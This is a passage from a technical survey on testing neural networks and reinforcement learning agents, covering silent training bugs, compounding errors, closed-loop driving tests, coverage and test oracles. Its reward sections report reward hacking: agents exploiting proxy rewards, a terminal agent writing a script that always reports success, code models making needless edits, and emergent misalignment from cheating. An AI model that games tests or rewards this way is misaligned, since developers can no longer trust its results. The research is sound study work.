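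DEFault's 63 per cent on real programs isn't directly comparable with 0.279, because that figure counts a diagnosis as correct if any one of several faults matches. Jahan's study also has only 38 programs and no naturally occurring faults. But the drop is large, and the result with shuffled labels is hard to explain in any other way.

### Errors that raise no alarm

All these tools were built for programs that visibly train badly, but some errors leave the training curves looking normal. When training is spread over many processors, a mistake in the communication between them can corrupt the calculation while the loss and the size of the gradients stay close to those of a correct program. *TTrace* (2025) looks for such errors by comparing the numbers inside the network with those from a reference program. Rounding also makes these numbers differ slightly, especially in the low-precision formats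 that large models use, so the tool uses a mathematical bound on rounding errors to decide which differences are suspicious.

TrainCheck, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), is designed for silent errors more generally and checks a training run using traces recorded from reference runs. *torchtest2* (2026), which introduces a tool for testing a model before training, examines the 18 silent errors released with TrainCheck. They include:

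- data lost in transfers between graphics processors;
- bugs in compilers and in software for distributed training;
- a training loop that never clears the gradients of earlier batches, so that they keep adding up;
- mistakes in the random seeds of the program that loads the data.

Only three of the 18 errors were in the model itself, where a test before training could find them. In one, the model kept switching off random neurons after training, so its answers varied from one run to the next. In another, a developer adapting an existing network to a new task had accidentally frozen the new output layer along with the old layers. Almost none of the network could learn, but the program ran without reporting an error. TrainCheck and the torchtest2 tool each detected both errors. To catch the frozen layer, torchtest2 trained the model on a single batch and found that it couldn't memorise even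 that.

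## What changes when a network's outputs decide its next inputs?

An agent's outputs affect its later inputs. If the parking agent steers too far left at one step, the car is in a slightly different place for all its later observations. A classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next image, so shuffling the MNIST test set doesn't change which images it gets wrong.

Most testing research has ignored how a network's outputs affect its next inputs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes that most work on verifying neural networks looks at single calls to the network, as in image classification. It reviews 18 papers on networks that make sequences of decisions, more than half of them from 2022 or early 2023.

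### A test is a starting point, and its result is an episode

A test of an agent begins with an environment configuration. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the result of a test as the sequence of states that follow from the starting state. The sequence ends when the agent crashes or the sequence reaches a maximum length, typically after hundreds of interactions.

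The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with four actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences over 10 steps, and more than a trillion over 20. The tester doesn't have to run them all, because a fixed policy in a simulator without randomness produces only one sequence from each starting configuration. But nobody knows in advance which configuration will lead to a crash.

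There are also too many configurations to try them all. In the car park with 20 spots, the target can be any of the 20, and each of the other 19 can be occupied or empty. That makes 20 · 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million layouts, before the tester varies the car's position and heading. At half a minute each, running every layout once would take ten years.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent makes a fatal error with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that an episode of T steps fails is

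1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵀ

A classifier that is right 99.9 per cent of the time is excellent, but an agent with the same error rate at each step would fail in most episodes of 1,000 steps if a single error were enough to cause failure. Assuming errors are independent, the agent's chance of making at least one is about 1 per cent over 10 steps, 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000 steps.

The calculation is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every error is fatal, whereas a driver who drifts ten centimetres, for example, can steer back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models recovery in language-model agents, which carry out long tasks step by step. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails with probability b. With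 q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, an agent that never recovers completes 100 steps without failing in only 11 per cent of runs. If r is 0.5, that rises to 77 per cent, although the agent makes errors just as often.

Errors are rarely independent either. If a hundred episodes contain a hundred fatal errors, but all of them occur in one episode, in a difficult car park, the other 99 episodes succeed. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on chains of dependent subtasks, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the subtasks when it did them separately. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 35 per cent (0.949²⁰) of chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the grading checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that matter for it.

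Dependence between steps can also make things worse, since one mistake may put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20, 48 and 33 per cent of failures on three benchmarks for language-model agents followed something like this pattern. The researchers classified the failures by hand, and deciding which steps were wrong is partly a matter of judgement. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. A tester should therefore measure the failure rate of whole episodes instead of calculating it from the error rate per step.

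### The compounding-error bound

The best-known mathematical result on this problem comes from imitation learning, which trains a network to copy an expert's actions. This is supervised learning, with the expert's actions as labels. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much worse than the expert such a network can be:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the network's policy, π* is the expert's, and J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits.

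The square comes from multiplying two quantities that can each grow with T. The network has T chances to depart from the expert, each with a probability of about ε. After the first departure it may be in states the expert never visited, where ε doesn't limit its error rate, so in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 10, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only one step. With 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so the tester learns nothing from it.

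An example by Matti Kääriäinen, cited by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, comes close to the worst case. Each prediction uses the previous one as input, and a mistake makes all later predictions wrong until a second mistake reverses them. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a sequence of 100 predictions contains 4.7 wrong ones on average, compared with 0.1 if the network always received the correct previous output.

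Recovery gives a much better bound. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

In this version, ε is the error rate in the states that the network itself visits. With u = 3, ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the extra cost is at most 3. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed a training method called DAgger. The network acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the network reaches, and the network is retrained with these answers added to the training data.

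Later work has shown that the effect of a long horizon depends on the kind of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, changing the loss function can be enough to stop a long horizon from hurting performance. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that is stable by itself.

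These results don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent trained by trial and error has already faced the consequences of its own mistakes and had a chance to learn how to recover. But the first bound is still relevant to testing any agent, since a low error rate on states someone else reached doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the states the agent reaches itself.

### Recorded frames and closed loops

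Developers can test a driving network on a recorded drive by showing it the frames and comparing its steering angles with the recorded ones. This is called open-loop, or offline, testing because the network's outputs don't move the car. In closed-loop, or online, testing, the network steers a car, usually a simulated one, and its steering determines the next frame.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and online testing on three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. All three are supervised models trained on recorded human driving, but a closed loop raises the same problem for them as for a reinforcement learning agent. The researchers created 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic. The simulator produced frames labelled with the steering angles needed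 to follow the road for the offline test, and the network drove in the simulator for the online test.

A network passed the offline test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The researchers chose these limits to match each other. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. If the car heads 2.5 degrees off course for that distance, it moves about a metre sideways.

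| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46 per cent of scenarios for Autumn, 63 per cent for Chauffeur and 60 per cent for Komanda. Nearly all the disagreements were failures that the offline test missed. In one scenario the error was below one degree on every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Such errors add up when they all go the same way and mostly cancel out when they alternate between left and right, but an average of absolute errors does not distinguish the two cases.

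Ul Haq and colleagues stress that large offline errors almost always went with unsafe driving, since 74 of the 76 offline failures also failed online. But the networks failed online in 224 of all 270 runs, so a bad offline result raised the chance of an online failure only from 83 to 97 per cent, and a good one lowered it only to 77 per cent. The comparison is also somewhat biased against offline testing, because it sets an average offline error against a maximum online deviation, and a car that fails on one bend can still have a good average.

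The researchers then looked for conditions, such as straight roads or clear weather, under which offline testing would be enough. They found none that predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71 per cent accuracy. One reason to expect this, given in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), is that a list of prediction errors doesn't show how small errors lead step by step to a failure.

Newer driving systems show the same problem, although recordings have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a finding by Waymo, the robotaxi company, that within one family of network designs, the error on recordings and the failure rate in a closed loop follow a power law as data and computing power grow. The relationship does not hold across different designs. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest error on recordings also drove worst, but the two tests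 did not rank all the models in the same order.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that testing on recordings can penalize good driving, because a network that safely overtakes a little later than the human driver did gets a worse score. Newer scoring methods that check for safety predict closed-loop results better than distance from the recorded path does, but they still rank some systems incorrectly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that recordings also can't show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. Recordings are therefore useful for comparing versions of one network and rejecting bad ones early, but a good score on them is weak evidence of safety.

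### The mistake may come long before the crash

When a classifier gives a wrong answer, the tester knows which input caused it, but an agent's wrong action may not have visible consequences until many steps later. For example, a car moving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 24 metres from a wall and has no room to swerve, it will hit the wall even if the agent brakes as hard as possible. The collision comes two seconds later. By then, an agent that acts ten times a second will have taken about 20 correct actions, so a tester who checks only the last action before the crash will miss the mistake.

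*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a state a "boundary state" if some of its next states lead inevitably to an unsafe one. In the example, this is the last moment when braking would still help. The tester replays a known sequence of actions to bring the car to the boundary state or a few steps short of it, then lets the agent act for a fixed number of steps. The tester can also vary the last few replayed actions. With four possible actions, covering every combination of the last three takes 4³ = 64 tests per boundary state.

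The delay also means a test can end too early. Ul Haq and colleagues found that the road was too short in the two scenarios that a network failed offline but passed online. On a longer road, the car would have drifted past the limit.

Language-model agents have a similar problem with unnoticed mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks more to the agent's inability to notice its first error and go back than to the number of errors, though the paper's evidence on recovery comes from a small sample.

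### States the agent could never reach

Waiting for an agent to get into trouble takes time, so a tester may want to alter its state directly. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that such attacks lead to unrealistic states. They call an episode valid if the environment's own transitions can lead from the initial state to every later state in it. Chauffeur, for example, predicts the steering angle from the last 100 frames, or five seconds of video. If a tester edits one frame so that the lane appears a metre further left, the car seems to jump sideways and back within a tenth of a second. No real drive contains such a jump, so an error on that frame is weak evidence of how the network drives.

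A state can also be physically possible but out of reach for a particular agent. A car can travel two metres behind a lorry at motorway speed, but an agent that always keeps 50 metres away won't get there by its own actions. A failure at two metres matters only if something else could put the car there, such as another driver cutting in. Zolfagharian and colleagues call an episode executable if the agent would choose the recorded action in every state.

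Altering an agent's observations is more reasonable when the alteration could really happen, like dirt on the camera. It then tests robustness rather than safe behavior under normal conditions. To test safety under normal conditions, it is safer to vary the starting configuration and let the simulator produce all the later states.

### Coverage for agents

Testers can measure coverage of an agent's states and actions as well as its neurons. Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, is a simple example. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state consists of the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. The agent can push left, push right or do nothing.

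Shi and colleagues proposed several criteria in 2024, which Guo and colleagues describe. All of them start from the range of states and actions that the agent explored during training:

- *k-multisection state coverage* divides the explored states into equal sections and measures the share that the tests visit.
- *State boundary coverage* measures whether the tests reach the edges of the explored range.
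- *State-action coverage* is the number of different pairs of state and action in the tests, divided by the number of possible pairs.
- *Optimized state coverage* divides up single state variables, pairs of variables or larger groups, and measures the share of the resulting combinations that the tests visit.

Dividing each of Mountain Car's two variables into ten sections gives 100 cells. A state with 24 variables would have 10²⁴ cells, far too many to visit. But 24 variables form only 276 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of sections, so covering every pair means reaching 27,600 combinations.

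A score of 100 per cent may be impossible because some cells are unreachable. For example, the car can't move left at top speed near the goal. It would have to come from beyond the goal, where the episode has already ended. For state-action coverage, 100 cells and three actions make 300 pairs, but a policy that always takes the same action within a cell can cover at most 100 of them.

The agent's own behaviour also affects the state coverage score. A tester can show a classifier any image, but an agent keeps the tests away from the states it avoids. Low coverage may therefore mean that the tests are weak, or just that the agent avoids dangerous states.

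*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead maps the states in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar states close together. It then lays a grid over the map and counts the occupied cells. This works for states with many variables and makes gaps easy to see. But t-SNE mainly preserves which states are neighbours and distorts larger distances, so a big gap on the map doesn't necessarily mean the agent has missed a wide range of states.

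Guo et al. describe a map of whole driving scenarios, arranged by the features that most affect safety. The map shows the area the tests span and the part of it where they fail. He et al. warn against comparing episodes only by their final states, because this discards the hundreds of states in between. MDPFuzz, a test generator for agents, instead estimates how common a whole sequence of states is among earlier tests.

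Neuron coverage doesn't look promising for testing agents either. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) trained two small networks on Mountain Car, in five rounds of 1,000 episodes each. The agent had 200 steps to reach the goal in each episode. The first network activated more of its neurons during training, an average of 95 per cent against 86 per cent for the second. But it reached the goal in only 42 per cent of its test episodes, compared with 77 per cent for the second.

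The correlation between neuron coverage and total reward was −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second. High coverage did not go with high reward in either network, and in the second it went with low reward. Perhaps an agent that has learned an efficient route repeats a few similar movements and needs fewer neurons for them.

Two networks and one toy problem are very little evidence, and Trujillo and colleagues call for larger studies. They also compared coverage with reward, not with the number of failures found, so their study doesn't show whether raising coverage would help a tester find crashes.

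### Valid tests without human labels

Agents are easier to test than classifiers in one respect, because a simulator can produce any number of new tests and nobody has to label them. Ul Haq and colleagues described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather and the speed of the car. They excluded impossible or illegal combinations, such as a car exceeding 20 kilometres an hour on a steep bend. The attributes allow more than four billion combinations, but 90 scenarios were enough to cover every pair of attribute values. The recorded test drive, by contrast, had only sunny weather.

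The oracle is also simple. The simulator tracks the positions of the car and the lane, so a program can check the distance between them in any weather. Changing the weather from sun to snow doesn't affect the rule that the car must stay in its lane, whereas altering an image can make its label wrong.

Each of these tests takes far more computing time than classifying an image. Simulating one scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer, and the whole study took about 350 hours for just over 700 scenarios.

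The results also depend on how realistic the simulator is. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of the real recording that had similar steering angles, and compared each network's average error on the two. The errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96 per cent of pairs for Autumn and 97 per cent for Komanda, but in only 66 per cent for Chauffeur. In the rest of Chauffeur's pairs, the error was always larger on the simulated images, so some of its failures in the simulator may not occur on a real road.

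## Can the reward show whether an agent has failed?

The easiest test oracle for an agent would be its return, the total reward over an episode, because a simulator already computes a reward at every step. The tester would run an episode and fail the agent if the return is low. This test has limited reliability because a reward carries less information than a label and because the people who write the reward can get it wrong.

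While a label gives the right answer for an input, the reward only scores the action the agent took, and nothing marks that action as right or wrong, as Lin, Meng and Zheng note in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). If the parking agent steers left and receives −3, the tester doesn't learn what reward it would have received for steering right. From a distant starting point, −3 may be the best score available. It may also be a low score worth accepting for a better angle ten steps later.

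### Functional faults and reward faults

Zolfagharian and colleagues give their distinction between functional and reward faults a formal definition. If rᵢ is the reward at step i and τ is a threshold that the tester sets, then

- an episode has a functional fault if it contains a state that breaks a stated requirement, whatever its return;
- an episode has a reward fault if Σᵢ rᵢ ≤ τ.

Their example is a car on a highway that earns +1 at each step above 60 miles an hour and −1 at each step below. An episode lasts ten seconds unless the car hits something first. Suppose the car takes ten steps a second and τ is 80:

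| Episode | Return | Functional fault | Reward fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph, no collision | 100 | no | no |
| 90 mph, collision after 9.5 seconds | 95 | yes | no |
| 25 mph, no collision | −100 | no | yes |
| 65 mph, collision after 2 seconds | 20 | yes | yes |

If a car that crashes at 90 miles an hour earns a higher return than one that drives slowly and safely, a tester who looks only at returns would pass the car that crashed and fail the safe one.

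Subtracting points for a collision exposes the failure only if the penalty is large enough. Subtracting 10 leaves the fast car with 85, which is still a pass, while subtracting 200 would make it fail. Zolfagharian and colleagues warn that episodes with unsafe actions can score acceptably even with a penalty. The designer has to weigh the penalty for every violation against everything else that the reward measures. Suppose a car loses one point per second of travel, stopping at a sign takes five seconds, and the penalty for ignoring the sign is 3 points. Then the car gains two points by ignoring the sign. A simulator that can detect an ignored stop sign in order to subtract points can also report it to the tester directly, so there is little reason to look for it in the return.

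The threshold for a reward fault is hard to set. The parking agent's penalty grows with its distance from the target, so a perfect drive from the far end of the car park earns less reward than a perfect drive from two spots away. A single threshold would flag long drives as faults even when the agent drove well.

### When every success earns the same return

In Cart Pole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. It earns one point for each step the pole stays up. Lin and colleagues point out that all successful tests therefore have the same return. With a limit of 500 steps, an episode scores 500 whether the pole hardly moves or tilts to 11 degrees, just short of the 12 degrees that count as a fall.

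A tester wants to tell these two episodes apart because a starting position close to the second is a good place to look for failures next. Most existing search methods use low returns for this. That works on a half-trained agent, whose returns vary a lot, but returns become less informative as the agent improves and failures become rare, which is when a search method would be most useful.

Some rewards do not saturate like this. For example, the parking agent's return still varies among successful episodes, although much of the variation reflects the length of the drive. When the reward does saturate, the tester can track a physical quantity instead, such as the largest angle of the pole. Lin and colleagues take another approach, Prior Random Testing, which starts from the configurations that look hardest to a person.

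### Training on a faulty reward

An incomplete reward is a poor oracle, and it can also produce a bad agent. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the policy an agent derives from it doesn't meet the user's expectations. One cause is that the user had wrong beliefs about the agent when writing the reward. Training on a misspecified reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want.

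Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. For each task they defined a "true" reward and one or more flawed substitutes, or proxies, nine in all. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong quantity or only part of the environment. They trained agents on the proxies, varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents with the true reward.

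In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp and the agent controls some of them. The true reward rises as the average journey time falls, while the proxy rises with average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic a little, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. In an invented example, if one car merges and all 21 cars then travel at 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If that car stays on the ramp and the other 20 travel at 30, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6. Stopping the car therefore raises the proxy, even though that car never finishes its journey.

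Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those cases the drop came suddenly as the networks grew. A tester who compares versions of an agent by their returns would choose the worst one in these cases. Good test results for a small network would also be weak evidence about a larger one trained on the same reward.

Checking that a proxy reward correlates with what people want can miss a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues ran this check on 30 episodes per agent and found strong positive correlations in most cases, including some where training went wrong. Among the cases they checked, only the highway merge had a negative correlation, so the check might have caught that failure.

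The count of five depends on accepting the researchers' idea of the true reward. In the diabetes task, the proxy was a medical measure of risk and the "true" reward was the patient's expected costs. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and many patients would call that a success. The traffic result is harder to dispute, and so is the case of some Atari agents that found a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level, so that it survived without having to shoot at anything.

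### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

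An agent trained on reward R shows goal misgeneralisation when it keeps its abilities in a new environment but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward R′, and so earns little of R. The formal definition in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also requires the behaviour to be more probable for a policy that pursues some goal than for an arbitrary policy. The paper calculates these probabilities for a small grid world. In its video game experiments, it infers the goal from where the agent went.

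R and R′ don't have to match perfectly in training. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward for no benefit.

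In goal misgeneralisation, unlike reward hacking, the reward is correct, so a tester can see the return fall when the agent ignores the coin. But it falls only if someone tests levels with the coin in a new place, because the agent looks fine in levels like the training ones. A return of zero also doesn't distinguish an agent that ran past the coin from one that fell into a pit, so Langosco and colleagues had to count these outcomes separately.

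The classifier that told castles from palaces by the sky had much the same fault, and similar remedies apply. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the target had always been in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers varied the target's position over quite a large area.

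### Language models that train on unit tests

These experiments used games and small simulations. Developers now train language models to write code by reinforcement learning, usually with a reward from unit tests, which are short automatic checks of whether a program gives the right output. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) studied what this reward teaches a model that repairs faulty programs. The model earned 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 otherwise.

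The pass rate rose and then levelled off. After that, the average edit on the training programs grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines, although each program had a fault in only one line. When the model was given 200 correct programs to debug, it left 30.8 per cent of them unchanged at the start of training but only 20.5 per cent by the end.

Their results on programs outside the training set are more mixed. The table compares three models before and after training on unit tests alone, with sizes in billions of weights:

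| | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs repaired (%) | 36.5 → 55.1 | 41.2 → 63.9 | 72.9 → 76.3 |
| Lines edited per program | 15.3 → 13.8 | 13.7 → 11.9 | 7.4 → 7.9 |
| Edited lines that were needed (%) | 35.8 → 30.0 | 43.9 → 41.7 | 49.8 → 43.2 |
| Correct programs left alone (%) | 30.6 → 19.3 | 36.6 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 26.9 |
| Correct programs broken (%) | 19.3 → 17.8 | 18.7 → 11.4 | 15.5 → 12.6 |

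After training, edits were larger only in the largest model, and only slightly. The evidence that training encourages needless changes to correct code is much stronger, since it holds at all three model sizes. Yet the models broke fewer correct programs than before, at least according to the tests. Most of the extra edits were probably harmless, but someone still has to read them, and the reward does not show that they occurred.

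Zhan and colleagues then added a term to the reward for edits that demonstrably repair a known fault and change little else. The smallest model's average edit fell to 3.0 lines, it left 48.0 per cent of correct programs unchanged, and its pass rate stayed at about 55 per cent. A designer can therefore add a missing requirement to the reward once someone has noticed it is missing.

The program that awards the reward can be faulty too. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which a language-model agent had to work out how an existing program compares version numbers and write a replacement. The supplied program was broken and reported success for every comparison, even obviously false ones. After a few trials the agent wrote a script that always reports success. The checker compared the two programs and gave full reward because they agreed. The agent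 arguably did reproduce the program it was given, but the script is useless for comparing version numbers.

Anthropic reported reward hacking in its real training environments in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in some of those environments. The model learned to cheat, and afterwards it also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Because the researchers had told the model about ways to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided. It does suggest that testing a model only on the tasks with the faulty reward would miss some of the misbehavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which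 used training outside Anthropic's systems, and published their code.

It is therefore worth testing the oracle before trusting it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) applies eight automatic checks to the scoring programs for the retail and airline versions of a language-model agent benchmark, and for a small synthetic benchmark. The researchers planted seven classes of defect in each program, and the checks detected every class in all three. Each class had several variants, so this does not mean they detected every defect. The retail and airline versions use the same scoring code, so the checks were tested on only two substantially different programs.

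### Checking the states instead

Mazouni and colleagues describe three alternatives to the return: explicit safety properties, metamorphic relations and differential testing. Safety properties are the simplest. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such an oracle as

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

The test case x consists of a starting state and a key that fixes all the random choices in the simulator. The function exec runs policy π from that state and returns the whole sequence of states. TC then checks the sequence, without using the reward, and returns 1 if it breaks a requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

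*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni et al., 2026), which presents a tool for testing agents, gives the example of a spaceship that has to land on a planet. If the reward puts too much weight on landing quickly, the agent may hit the ground at high speed. A suitable oracle checks whether the ship landed without crashing or running out of fuel, regardless of the reward. A program can then run thousands of landings with different winds, positions and amounts of fuel, and flag every crash.

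One rule, such as that a car must stay in its lane, can be used to check every episode, whereas a classifier's tester needs a person to label each new image. But this advantage is limited to requirements that someone can express in terms of the simulator's states. A rule against hitting a parked car is easy to write down. It is harder to write one for merging considerately, or for changing no more of a program than necessary when the tester doesn't already know the right repair. Testing agents against such requirements needs human judgement as much as testing classifiers does.

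### Could the agent have avoided the crash?

Even a certain crash isn't proof of a fault in the agent. Traffic may leave a car no way out, and a two-legged robot may start in a position from which nothing could keep it upright. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, therefore define a fault by comparison with the best possible policy. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s, and P\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. Then s exposes a fault in π if

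P(π, s) > P\*(s)

When the best possible driver would crash in 30 per cent of episodes from some state, an agent has a fault there only if it crashes more often than that, for example in 50 per cent of episodes.

The difficulty is that nobody knows P\*, except in very small problems. Eniser and colleagues get round this with a metamorphic relation between a task and an easier version of it. On a highway, the easier version t might be the same scene s with one car removed. A policy that gets through s could make the same moves in t and get through that too, so P\*(t) can't be higher than P\*(s). Now suppose that the agent fails more often in the easier scene. Then

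P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t)

and the agent must have a fault in t. For example, if it crashes in 10 per cent of episodes with three cars ahead and in 25 per cent with two, some policy would do better with two, and the tester can be sure of this without ever finding that policy.

A quicker version fixes the random seed and runs each scene once. If the agent succeeds in the harder scene and fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. A decision can be unlucky with one seed and still be right on average, so this result is weaker evidence of a fault.

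Eniser and colleagues tried both versions on a simple highway game, where they could also calculate the exact number of faults. Averaged over eight runs, the version with probabilities found 553.2 of 588.7 faults, and the version with fixed seeds found 71.2 of 79.8. A cruder rule, that the agent should make the same decision in both scenes, found only 40.3. In a moon-landing game, at least half of the failures on the test states were unavoidable, so blaming the agent for every failure would have at least doubled the fault count.

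The figure of 553.2 may include some false alarms. The researchers estimated each probability from 50 runs and compared each scene with up to 500 harder ones. With so many comparisons, a harder scene will sometimes look safer by chance. They leave a proper statistical test to future work. Fixing the seed avoids false alarms of this kind.

The method also depends on the easier task being easier for the agent. In the highway game, the other cars never change lane or speed, so removing one doesn't make the task harder. On a real road, the driver behind it might speed up into the gap. The method also can't detect a failure that occurs in every version of a task, because it relies on the agent doing better in a harder version.

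Eniser and colleagues designed their easier tasks by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) generates them automatically for classical planning, in which a formal model lists every action and its effects. Its oracles found faults much faster than methods that search for a better solution, and combining the two approaches was almost always best. Most simulators lack such a model. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies metamorphic relations to robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

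### Comparing the agent with a reference

A more direct way to prove that a failure was avoidable is to find a way to avoid it. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) rewinds a failed drive to a set time before the failure and reruns the same planner (the software that chooses the car's path) with different settings. If any settings complete the drive safely, the failure was avoidable. If none do, it may still have been avoidable with a different planner.

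A reference solver must not use information that the agent lacks. If it is given the whole scenario in advance, it can start braking before the other car begins to cut in, and no real driver could match it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by fixing the attacking car's movement first, then searching for a safe response that begins only after the attack becomes visible. In one cut-in, the safe response was to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary, so a planner that crashes in that scenario has failed a solvable test. Learned planners failed more often in the generated scenarios than in the ones the method started from.

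A reference can also reveal an agent that merely does worse than it could. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) record an agent's episodes during safety testing and train a second agent, the challenger, on the recordings. They run both agents from the same starting state and report a problem if the challenger's return is higher. Each starting state therefore has its own standard, so the method doesn't need a single threshold. It reported an average of 2,518 problems per task across five simulated tasks.

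That number is hard to interpret, because the researchers counted differences of any size, and they counted starting states rather than causes. He and colleagues also argue that an agent is close to the best possible if its challenger can't beat it. This seems too generous, because the challenger has learned only from that agent's own episodes, which may not include a better approach. The comparison also relies on the reward, so if the reward favours ignoring stop signs, a challenger that ignores more of them wins.

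Pan and colleagues compared agents without using the reward. They measured, in several ways, how far an agent's choices of action differed from those of a small network whose behaviour people had approved. On five traffic and epidemic tasks, they scored each measure by the chance that it ranks an unacceptable agent above an acceptable one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best score was 88.9 per cent, but every measure fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. An agent can differ from the approved network because it is worse or because it is better, and the size of the difference doesn't show which.

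## How can a bug be told from an unlucky training run?

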